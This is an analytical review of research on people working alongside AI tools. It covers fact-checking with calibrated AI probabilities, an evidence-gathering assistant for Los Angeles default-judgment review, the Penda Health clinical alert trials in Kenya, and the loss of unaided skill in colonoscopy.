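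Paying people for accuracy may not restore their effort. Suppose an AI is wrong once in 100 statements and workers earn 35 cents per correct answer. A worker who catches every error earns on average only about a third of a cent more per statement than one who copies the AI. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the payment needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. They propose planting known errors and paying a bonus for each one a worker corrects. The reward for checking then depends on how many errors the employer plants, however good the AI is. The proof assumes that workers weigh only pay against effort.

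Participants underused the AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own evidence. They were wrong 29% of the time when they were certain that a statement was false, and 16% of the time when they were certain that it was true.

The researchers estimated how much weight the fact-checkers gave to their own evidence and to the AI, in order to separate overconfidence from distrust of the AI. On the scale from the chest X-ray experiment, where 1 is the correct weight for independent evidence, the fact-checkers gave their own evidence 1.6 and the AI 0.8. Radiologists had given their own reading about 0.9 and the AI about 0.26. Removing the fact-checkers' overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their response to the AI would have raised it by 0.1.

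Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the reverse. This is speculative, because they did not register the analysis in advance and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way. The radiologists' weights also changed a lot when researchers corrected for biased probabilities.

If overconfidence is the main cause, telling people that the AI is reliable will not help much. They would have to learn how often they themselves are wrong. The participants saw the right answer after every statement, yet their accuracy barely improved with practice.

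A designer could instead exaggerate the AI's confidence, for example by showing 100% whenever the real figure is at least 75%. The researchers calculated that a version of this would yield 74.7% accuracy if people believed the figures shown. Once people learned what those figures meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for showing the real figures.

### A projection for GPT-5.6 Sol

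By 2026, GPT-4o was far behind the best models. The researchers therefore let GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, search the web and obtained its probabilities for 5,000 of the statements. They combined these probabilities with the V(x) they had estimated in 2024. The results are a projection, since no participant judged any statements with Sol's help.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
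|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, AI shown | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Selective automation, AI shown | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements people decide | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, people would still judge 139 of every 1,000 statements, but this would prevent only about four mistakes compared with full automation, an accuracy gain of 0.4 percentage points before rounding. Most of these 139 statements would have probabilities near 0.33 or 0.69, where a person and the AI are about equally accurate.

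The projection assumes that people would respond to a probability from Sol exactly as others did to one from GPT-4o. They might follow a better AI more readily, or put in less effort. Professional fact-checkers might also do better than lay people on the uncertain statements, which would make the human share of the work more valuable.

The answer key is another weakness. The researchers examined 20 of the statements where Sol's answer differed from the key and found the key wrong or ambiguous in 12. Sol's real accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, though a sample of 20 is too small to tell by how much.

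### What the word "true" conceals

Selective automation assigns each case to the more accurate decision-maker, but even that decision-maker may have a high chance of error. Suppose the AI approves 1,000 claims at x = 0.95. If it is calibrated, about 50 of them are false. A published list that marks all 1,000 as "true" hides this. If the list shows the 0.95 beside each claim, readers can tell that about one in 20 is false, though not which ones.

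The probabilities are more useful when they vary. The policy in the experiment automates every statement above 0.69, so suppose the list also contains 1,000 claims that the AI approved at 0.70. About 300 of these are false. An editor has time to recheck half of the 2,000 claims. If every claim is marked only "true", she has to choose at random and will find about 175 of the 350 errors. If the list includes the probabilities, she can recheck the claims at 0.70 and find about 300 errors.

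Readers also need to know how reliable the human decisions are. When participants saw a probability of 57%, more than a third of their decisions were wrong. Under this policy, a note that a person had checked the claim would mark the less reliable decisions, because people get the statements the AI is least certain about and often find them hard too. Readers might find such a note reassuring.

### When 0.95 no longer means 95%

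All of this depends on calibration. If only 85% of the claims assigned a probability of 0.95 are true, the 1,000 approved claims contain 150 errors instead of 50, and the stored probability misleads anyone who relies on it.

The rule for dividing cases can also fail. Suppose the AI gives a group of claims a 0.80 probability of being true, but only 57% of them are. The rule would automate these claims and label them all true, so it would get 57% right. People who saw the correct figure of 57% would have got about 64% right.

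An AI model's own statements of confidence are rarely good enough for this purpose. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found that all eight models they tested on questions involving images were overconfident on average. Even Claude Sonnet 5, the best calibrated model in their text-only test, was overconfident by 10 points. The fact-checking researchers could correct GPT-4o's scores because they had known answers for nearly 42,000 statements, which few organisations checking new claims would have.

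A calibrated AI can also become miscalibrated when the mix of true and false claims changes. In the experiment, about 65% of statements were true, which is odds of 1.9 to 1. A probability of 0.95 is odds of 19 to 1, so the AI's evidence multiplied the starting odds by about ten. If a newsroom used the same AI on viral posts and only 30% of them were true, the starting odds would be 0.43 to 1. Multiplying by ten gives 4.3 to 1, or a probability of 81%. Of 1,000 claims that the AI approved at 0.95, about 190 would be false.

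By the same calculation, claims near the cut-off would be true less often. Only about 35% of those the AI scores at 0.70 would be true, but the system would still approve them as true.

In this example, the AI still ranks claims correctly, so the newsroom can fix the problem by recalibrating its scores. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that a severe shift may also make the ranking wrong, in which case the model needs retraining. Replacing the AI model can also break the guarantee. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), a filter meant to guarantee the accuracy of AI-generated claims proved unreliable when researchers had calibrated it on claims from a different model.

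A system can be well calibrated overall and still make predictable mistakes. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, but whose errors all come from confusing minutes with hours. Similarly, 40 of the 50 errors among claims at 0.95 might come from just 100 claims about medicine. Readers of those 100 claims would see a stated probability of 95%, but 40% of the claims would be wrong.

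### Checking the claims that nobody checked

An organisation can't discover such problems from the cases its staff decide, because people who see only claims scored between 0.33 and 0.69 can't observe how the system performs at 0.95. Choi and colleagues warn that audits focused on low-confidence answers under-represent confident errors. They recommend sampling at random within each confidence band and weighting each band's results by its size. This gives a valid estimate of overall accuracy even if the confidence scores are miscalibrated.

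The audits would have to check calibration in each band, and separately for important topics. The organisation must therefore keep x, because auditors can't tell from a record of only "true" or "false" whether the AI was as reliable as its probabilities implied. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a control chart that detects a loss of calibration using only the probabilities and the outcomes. But frequent checks need a method designed for repeated testing. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) notes that someone who runs an ordinary significance test every day will almost certainly get false alarms within a year.

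An organisation can also use random checks to adjust how much it automates. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, describe a method in which a person reviews every case below a confidence cut-off and a random share of those above it, say 5%. At that rate, each error found above the cut-off represents about 20 errors, so the method raises the cut-off sharply. It lowers the cut-off slightly for each error found below it.

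If the organisation wants only 10% of the AI's errors to escape review, the method makes each upward step of the cut-off 170 times as large as a downward one. The cut-off then settles where people find about 170 errors below it for every one they find in a spot check above it. At that point there are about 20 errors above the cut-off for every 170 below it. People find one of those 20, so 19 of the 190 errors, or 10%, escape.

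This works even if the confidence scores are miscalibrated or the mix of cases changes. But it assumes that the reviewer is always right, which the faulty answer key calls into question. The guarantee is also weak when the AI makes few errors. It limits only the share of errors that go undetected, so readers still need calibrated probabilities to know how much to trust a particular claim.

The organisation would also have to keep checking V(x), because its staff or their effort may change. To do this, it needs a small random sample of confident cases in which people see the AI's probability before they decide. Reviewers who audit the AI for errors should still not see that probability.

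## Gathering evidence for court review of default judgments

In the fact-checking experiment, people had to find their own evidence. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) used debt cases from Los Angeles to test an assistant that gathers the evidence for court reviewers.

### Why a court checks an unopposed claim

If a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment and win without a trial. Defendants respond in only 6% of the debt collection cases filed at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. A plaintiff who wins may be able to take part of the defendant's wages.

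A claim can be wrong even if the defendant never responds. Many plaintiffs are debt buyers, companies that have bought unpaid debts from the original lender or from another buyer. They may ask for the wrong sum, sue too late, or be unable to prove that they own the debt. Normally the defendant would point this out, but in a default case only the court can, so its staff check each filing against more than a dozen legal requirements. Staff receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year, and Worledge and colleagues estimate that they have about four minutes for each.

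The researchers audited 188 debt-buyer cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. Of these, 4% had a defect that should have prevented any judgment, 10% should have resulted in a smaller award, and 32% contained errors that the plaintiff should have corrected before judgment. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the grounds the audit covered, although six had defects of the most serious kind. A defendant or employer could not have told from those six judgments that they were unsound.

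### What the assistant shows the reviewer

A case file averages about 55 pages, some of them scanned images. The software converts the pages to text and splits seven legal requirements into smaller questions. For each question, it retrieves the 4 or 10 pages that seem most relevant, and a language model (GPT-4.1) extracts the quotations and tables that bear on the answer. The software then searches the original file for each extract, discards those it can't find, and replaces the rest with the document's exact wording. The model writes its answer after this check, so it has no invented quotations to work from.

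For each question, the assistant also recommends an answer, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation and quotations linked to their pages in the file. The study compared this whole package with no help, so it can't separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the gathered evidence. An earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, which Worledge and colleagues cite, suggests that pointing readers to the source text helps. Among 206 law students reading legal complaints, AI highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

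### Law students in place of court staff

The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the assistant. After 80 minutes of training, each student was to review 12 cases, with a limit of ten minutes per case. That would have produced 792 reviews, but the analysis uses only 408 (204 from each group), and the paper does not explain the difference.

Law students often become court clerks, and the Los Angeles court is considering having clerks review default judgments. But court staff often have months of practice and feedback from judges, while the students were new to the task. The students also had more than twice as long per case and a checklist of requirements, which the court's standard procedure lacks. Even without the assistant, the students rejected more defective cases than the court had.

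With the assistant, average accuracy per requirement rose from about 88% to 94%, and average time fell from about 49 seconds to 37. For a case with seven requirements, that cut the time from 5.8 minutes to 4.3, but the aided students still took slightly longer than court staff do now. At that pace, the court would get a more careful review for about the same amount of work, but would not get through more cases.

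### Fewer valid filings rejected

Reviewers could mistakenly accept a requirement that the filing failed or reject one that it met. The counts below are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that Worledge and colleagues report for each requirement. Each arrow goes from the count for reviewers without the assistant to the count for reviewers with it.

| Requirement | Defective | Defects missed | Valid but rejected | Time saved |
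|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment proven and recent enough | 32 | 3 → 1 | 42 → 23 | 34% |
| Debtor's address proven | 19 | 6 → 7 | 25 → 9 | 31% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 18 | 7 → 1 | 13 → 18 | 24% |
| Balance proven | 14 | 3 → 2 | 26 → 9 | 30% |
| Every sale of the debt proven | 6 | 3 → 3 | 22 → 11 | 18% (not significant) |
| Proof that the defendant agreed to the debt | 0 | none to miss | 10 → 4 | 7% (not significant) |
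| Sworn declaration present | 0 | none to miss | 7 → 3 | 30% |
| Total | 89 | 22 → 14 | 145 → 77 | 26% |

Recall, the share of defects that reviewers caught, rose from 75% to 84%. Precision, the share of their rejections that were right, rose from 32% to 49%, so about half of their rejections were still wrong even with the assistant.

The assistant removed 76 errors, of which 68 were rejections of valid requirements. The other eight were missed defects, and six of them concerned whether the request matched the complaint. Worledge and colleagues describe the change on that requirement as one or two cases, but their figures imply six. On the other requirements, reviewers caught 58 of 71 defects with help and 56 without. Eleven of the reviewed cases had a defect that should have prevented any judgment. Unaided students rejected eight of them, and aided students rejected nine.

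This makes the result less relevant to the court than the headline figures suggest. The students tended to reject too many filings, while the court rejects hardly any. Wrongly rejecting a filing delays a debt buyer, but missing a defect can cost a defendant part of her wages, and the study provides little evidence that the assistant reduces missed defects. Worledge and colleagues suggest that the students rejected filings so readily that there was little room for improvement, and that the court might gain more. That is plausible, but testing it would require a study with court staff.

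Some of the errors may also be disagreements about the right answer. The answer key was the majority vote of three law student research assistants on each case. On the last payment date, for example, two of them agreed only 88% of the time.

### Catching the assistant's mistakes

The assistant alone averaged about 93% accuracy and was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements. Students who used the assistant averaged about 94% and were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven. Using the assistant clearly improved students' accuracy (augmentation), but the evidence that students with the assistant outperform the assistant alone (synergy) is weak, because that difference was not statistically significant.

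Worledge and colleagues report that users gave the right answer in most cases where the assistant recommended the wrong one. The researchers did not record users' judgments before showing them the recommendation, so the reliance ratios described earlier can't be calculated. Instead, they compared users with unaided students who had reviewed the same cases. Wrong recommendations sometimes led users into errors that unaided students had avoided, but correct recommendations prevented errors more often.

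The same figures imply that users often overruled good advice. The assistant was wrong on roughly 100 of the 1,428 requirements compared. If users caught more than half of those mistakes, they followed at most about 50. They made 91 errors in total, so in around 40 or more of them they had rejected a correct answer from the assistant.

### When checking is faster than finding

The students saved about a third of their time on the four requirements that make a reviewer search many pages for a particular fact. They saved less when the evidence was in a predictable place, as with the proof of agreement, or when they had to reason about several documents together, as with the sales of the debt. Worledge and colleagues conclude that designers should look for tasks in which people can verify an answer faster than they could produce it.

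To illustrate this condition with invented figures, suppose a reviewer needs 60 seconds to find the date of the last payment herself, but only 15 to read a quotation that the assistant has highlighted. Each good quotation saves her 45 seconds. If the assistant finds none, she loses the 15 seconds she spent reading its answer and must still do the 60-second search. If one question in ten has no quotation, she averages 21 seconds per question. If more than three in four have none, she would be faster without the assistant.

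Quotations will be available for most questions about a valid filing, but a defective filing is more likely to lack the evidence to quote. The time savings should therefore be largest for the filings that need the least scrutiny. Worledge and colleagues do not report time separately for valid and defective filings, so we can't check this.

### A document that isn't there

Suppose the assistant reports that a filing contains no sworn declaration. It can't cite a passage to prove this. The declaration may be missing, or it may be a blurred scan that the software misread, or it may be outside the few pages the assistant retrieved. To find out, the reviewer has to go through all 55 pages, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save her. Accepting the answer without looking saves time but leaves it unverified.

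The study barely tested this situation. Two requirements, the sworn declaration and the proof of agreement, depend on whether a particular document is present, and neither was defective in any of the cases. The closest test was proof of who owned the debt. If a bank sold a debt to one company, which sold it to a second, which sold it to the plaintiff, the filing must prove all three sales. In six reviews that proof was inadequate, and students missed three of the six with or without the assistant. Six reviews are too few to support a conclusion, but accurate quotations about two of the sales can make the file look complete, because nothing on the screen shows that evidence of the third is missing.

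The assistant could instead list every expected sale, leave a blank beside any it could not document, and identify the pages it searched and those it could not read. The reviewer would then know where to look, although checking a blank would still take longer than checking a quotation.

### A true quotation that proves too little

The quotation check confirms that the quoted words are in the file, but not that they support the conclusion. In an example from Worledge and colleagues, the assistant quotes the complaint, which gives December 4, 2022 as the date of the last payment. The quotation shows that the plaintiff alleged a date, but the law requires evidence in a sworn declaration to prove it. If the account statements showed that the last payment was actually in 2018, the plaintiff would have sued after the four-year limit, even though the quotation was accurate.

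The assistant's design accounts for this problem by including a separate question about proof. But if the model answers by quoting the complaint again, the software will accept the quotation. A reviewer who only clicks the link will find the highlighted sentence where it should be. To notice the mistake, she has to check what kind of document she is reading and look for a different date elsewhere in the file.

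Saha and Shukla (2026), in *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment*, distinguish relevant evidence from sufficient evidence. Their software compares an organisation's written security policies with 1,007 standard requirements. A policy might require periodic reviews of user accounts without specifying who does them or how often. The software therefore labels coverage as full, partial or absent, and lists what is missing. Experts judged more than 40% of the requirements to be partly covered in each of two organisations, and a yes-or-no label would have misdescribed these.

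Reviewers checked 200 requirements from each organisation and found that the best passage the software had retrieved was enough on its own to judge coverage in 69% of cases for one and 65.5% for the other. Saha and Shukla warn that labelling partial coverage as full creates false assurance. They tested older models against expert labels and did not study whether the third label changes what people decide. The court assistant has only two labels, so a "Satisfied" based on weak evidence looks the same as one based on conclusive proof.

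### Signals that the evidence is incomplete

Researchers have tried to make literature-screening and diagnostic software report when its evidence is insufficient. The two studies below are benchmarks that score software against known answers, without human users.

Scientists who review the research on a drug first decide from titles and abstracts which papers to read in full, but abstracts often leave out information they need. In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026) had a language model make these decisions for eight reviews. A separate classifier marked a paper "MAYBE" if its probabilities for including and excluding the paper were within 15 percentage points of each other.

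The mark was a weak signal of relevance. It covered 14.5% of all papers and 21% of the relevant ones. A looser rule covered 42% of all papers and 53% of the relevant ones, not much better than marking 42% at random. These figures are also an imperfect test of the mark, because a relevant paper doesn't need one if the language model has already included it. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha do not report how many of the model's mistakes the mark catches, which a reviewer would want to know.

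The language model's expressions of uncertainty seemed even less useful. It hedged or reported less than high confidence on 22% of papers. The researchers then had their program ask it to reconsider these papers using the classifier's analysis, and report that it never changed a decision. They conclude that language models cannot identify and fix their own doubtful cases, and recommend sending such cases to a person. But the result is questionable, because a second, longer prompt for 22% of papers should have raised the average amount of text the model processed, and the reported average is almost exactly the same as with a single prompt. Either the count leaves out the second prompts or the model never received them.

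*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a better signal. A small language model questions a simulated patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. The program then removes the diagnosis and reasoning, and has the same model rate whether the remaining evidence is sufficient for a diagnosis. This keeps a persuasive argument from influencing the rating.

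The model chooses from five answers, ranging from "Not sufficient at all" to "Fully sufficient", which are worth 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The program reads the model's probability for each answer, corrects for its bias towards certain answers when given no evidence, and uses the corrected probabilities to calculate a weighted average. If these are 60% for the top answer, 30% for the next and 10% for the middle one, the score is 0.6 + 0.225 + 0.05, or 0.875.

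The model correctly diagnosed 84% of 551 patients with common acute conditions. In the half with the highest scores, it was right 98.9% of the time, with 3 errors. The other 85 errors were in the half that the system would send to a doctor.

The signal failed in three situations:

- **The model misread adequate evidence.** One patient had gallstones with an inflamed gallbladder, and the model diagnosed only the pain that gallstones cause. The score was a high 0.853, because the evidence really was sufficient. A rating that leaves out the diagnosis can't reveal that the diagnosis is wrong.
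- **The cases were too hard for the model.** On a benchmark that covered many medical specialties, only 55% of the diagnoses in the higher-scoring half were right, compared with 48% overall.
- **Important evidence was missing.** With complete records for 181 liver cancer patients, the higher-scoring half contained one error in 91. When the researchers removed all the imaging reports, it contained 14. That is 85% accuracy, not far above the 79% for all patients without imaging.

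The third failure matters most for the court because a missing scan is like a missing declaration. The failure happened partly because the rule accepts the best-scoring half of the cases, even if every file lacks the same evidence. Running the model five times and taking the most common diagnosis corrected the gallbladder case, but the model often repeated the same error when imaging was missing.

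Qiu and colleagues therefore require a hospital to test the system on a sample of its own cases with known diagnoses before automating anything. The hospital proceeds only if it can be confident that at least 95% of the accepted diagnoses are right. In simulations with the incomplete liver records, this test blocked automation at least 98.5% of the time. The test protects a hospital whose records generally lack imaging, but it would not protect a single patient whose scan is missing when everyone else's is present.

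For cases that go to a doctor, Qiu and colleagues recommend showing the evidence and a warning but hiding the model's diagnosis to avoid biasing the doctor. The court assistant instead shows its recommendation with the evidence. The year-long study that Worledge and colleagues plan at the Los Angeles court could compare the two displays. The researchers could also remove a declaration or a record of sale from some valid filings and measure how often staff notice.

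## A second check in Kenyan clinics and the question of lasting skill

The Los Angeles assistant recommends an answer before the reviewer has formed one. At Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, clinicians write their notes and enter their decisions first, and a language model then checks both for mistakes. Researchers have studied this tool, AI Consult, in two large comparisons. Clinicians made fewer errors with it in the first, but researchers found no clear benefit to patients in the second.

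### Green, yellow and red

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised year of practice and often has no specialist to ask. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool fits into a visit. The patient's record has fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Each time the clinician finishes typing in a field, the software sends what she has written so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The reply usually arrives within about three seconds and has one of three colours.

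| Colour | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell | Nothing, but she can open it |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | A pop-up | Read and acknowledge it before continuing |

After she acknowledges a red alert, she can change her decision or keep it. If she changes it, the software checks again.

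The earlier version of Penda's tool ran only when clinicians pressed a button, which they did in about 60% of visits. An automatic check covers every visit but can annoy clinicians so much that they ignore it, so Penda had to decide how serious a problem must be before the software interrupts. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert. Gaps in the patient's history triggered too many alerts in testing, so Penda made that threshold more lenient.

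### Fewer errors in the notes

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

In the main period, from March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in ordering tests. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%, so errors remained common even with the tool.

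The main result measures the combined effect of the tool and coaching, and coaching probably accounts for part of the improvement. In the first month, when clinicians had the tool but little encouragement to use it, errors fell by only 6% in diagnosis and 4% in treatment, and both reductions could be due to chance. The software also ran for the comparison group without showing them its alerts, so Penda could see that clinicians with the tool were leaving almost as many red alerts unresolved as those without it. Penda then made the software faster, arranged coaching from colleagues and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with others'. By the end, about 20% of visits with the tool finished with an unresolved red alert, compared with 40% without it.

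Clinicians made fewer errors with the tool, but their visits took longer. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, so clinicians did not gain capacity to see more patients.

The physicians judged care only from the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more. Suppose two clinicians each ask about a child's vaccinations, but only one writes down the answer, because the tool reminded her. The other appears to have made an error, although both children got the same care. Fuller notes could therefore explain some of the drop in history errors, but they are less likely to explain why wrong prescriptions also became rarer.

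Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the raters did not know which clinicians had the tool, their disagreements more likely obscured a real difference than created a false one.

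OpenAI, which had a stake in the result, funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much such interests can distort a comparison, but they do not replace an independent test.

### No clear difference for patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a more independent trial at all 16 clinics. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

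The trial was cluster-randomised. The researchers assigned the tool by clinician instead of by patient, because a clinician who has learned something from the tool can't forget it for the next patient. Of the 103 clinicians, 52 had the tool. Research assistants who did not know which clinicians had it phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

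Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the two groups worked at different clinics. At one clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 329 of the patients and those without it saw 24, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example shows how this can reverse a result:

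| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 failures in 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 in 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 96 in 3,000 (3.2%) | 40 in 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Both clinics | 104 in 4,000 (2.6%) | 70 in 4,000 (1.8%) |

Here, the tool prevents a fifth of failures at each clinic but looks harmful overall because it was used mostly where patients were sicker. The adjusted figure is therefore fairer. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports this figure as a "23% decrease" in treatment failures, although the raw number of failures was slightly higher with the tool.

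A panel of Kenyan family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. These ratings are process measures of whether clinicians did what experts consider right, unlike treatment failure, which is a patient outcome.

### How care can improve when outcomes don't

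Many illnesses in primary care clear up whatever the clinician does. Michigan Public describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, his cold would probably have cleared up, and the visit might have been recorded as a success in a phone call two weeks later.

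Failures were also too rare for the trial to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. The tool might instead prevent 15% of failures, about the same as the reduction in errors in the earlier study. With 4,700 patients in each group, there would then be 94 failures without the tool and 80 with it. Chance alone would change that gap of 14 by more than 13 in about a third of such trials.

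A trial would need about 95,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting that benefit, according to a standard formula and allowing for similarities between patients of the same clinician. Hospital admissions and deaths are rarer still, affecting only 31 patients in the analysis. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* estimates that a trial could need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on these outcomes.

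Two weeks is also too short to see some benefits. Better treatment of high blood pressure may prevent a stroke years later, but it will rarely change how a patient feels after 14 days.

Clinicians often did not follow the advice fully either. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, which suggests automation neglect. They judged only 42 alerts unsafe or inappropriate, so the trial provides much less evidence about automation bias than trials in which researchers planted errors in the advice.

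Better notes may also make care look more improved than it was, because clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record. Agweyu and colleagues found little change in the specific decisions they examined. Among patients with a fever, for example, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. These groups were small, so the researchers could have missed a moderate improvement.

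The control group may also have benefited from earlier use of the tool. The trial began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the control group had probably just spent weeks using it. If they had learned from it, the difference between the groups would have shrunk.

Patient outcomes can be misleading too. Korom and colleagues found that patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care outside Penda (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Some patients apparently want an antibiotic whether or not they need one. If the tool stops unnecessary prescriptions, more patients could go elsewhere even as their care improves.

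The confidence interval for the adjusted result runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large effect on short-term failures is therefore unlikely at these clinics, which already audited their care closely. A small benefit remains plausible, and preventing even a few failures per 1,000 patients could justify a tool that costs about four cents per patient. The median visit in the trial took 11 minutes in both groups, so the trial doesn't support the concern about longer visits raised by the first study.

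### What a green tick leaves open

A tool that interrupts only for likely problems is silent most of the time, and clinicians have to decide what the silence means. Penda added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert was coming. The tick means that the check has run and the model found no problem serious enough to mention, but the clinician's decision could still be wrong.

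Korom and colleagues compared the final colour for each part of a visit with the physicians' ratings. The table shows the share of visits in which the physicians found an error. It includes visits in which the software ran invisibly.

| | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 14.5% | 22.7% | 33.3% |
| Tests | 30.7% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| Diagnosis | 20.5% | 35.3% | 46.2% |
| Treatment | 33.6% | 54.0% | 68.1% |

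For diagnosis and treatment, the colours make uncertainty partly visible, because errors were about twice as common after a red alert as after a green tick. But physicians still found an error in a fifth of green diagnoses and a third of green treatment plans. For tests, the colour did not indicate whether an error was more likely. Some of these errors are debatable, given how often the physicians disagreed, but a clinician who reads green as "correct" will be too confident.

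The model can also check only what is in the notes. If Njeri had not recorded the boy's heart rate, the software should have flagged the missing figure. But if a clinician writes "chest clear" without listening properly, the notes look complete and the software shows a green tick.

Penda's safety reports include three cases in which the model failed to suggest a safer course. In one, a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and in another, a clinician missed a positive test for a stomach infection. Neither study measured whether clinicians check their own work less carefully because they expect the tool to catch mistakes. Njeri told Michigan Public that the tool can let her know she is "on the right track", which is reassuring, but a tick can't establish that she is.

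### Learning from the alerts

Clinicians who use such a tool every day might learn from it or come to depend on it. Their own skill matters because they must catch what the tool misses and work without it if it becomes unavailable.

In the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool seemed to learn. At the start, 45% of their visits had a red alert the first time the software checked some part of the notes. By the end, 35% did, while the rate in the comparison group stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before the software pointed them out.

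The comparison group makes this better evidence than a before-and-after figure, since a change in the season or in the mix of patients should have affected both groups. But the clinicians were graded by the same model that taught them, so they may have become better at medicine or only better at writing notes that GPT-4o rates highly. They also still had the tool, so the study didn't test how they would perform without it.

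### Colonoscopy on the days without AI

Researchers have measured unaided performance more directly in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

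*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compares examinations from the three months before the introduction with those from AI-free days in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

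Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused this, it is a serious loss that patients can't see. In an interview carried by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". Doctors who are used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less actively when no marks appear. Such a change in attention could happen much faster than the loss of a skill built up over decades.

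Every doctor in the study was exposed to AI, so there is no comparison group. Sánchez notes that a longer-term trend, the season or a different mix of patients could each explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. Adjusting for age and sex made the fall slightly larger. But the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, and detection rates vary greatly with that reason.

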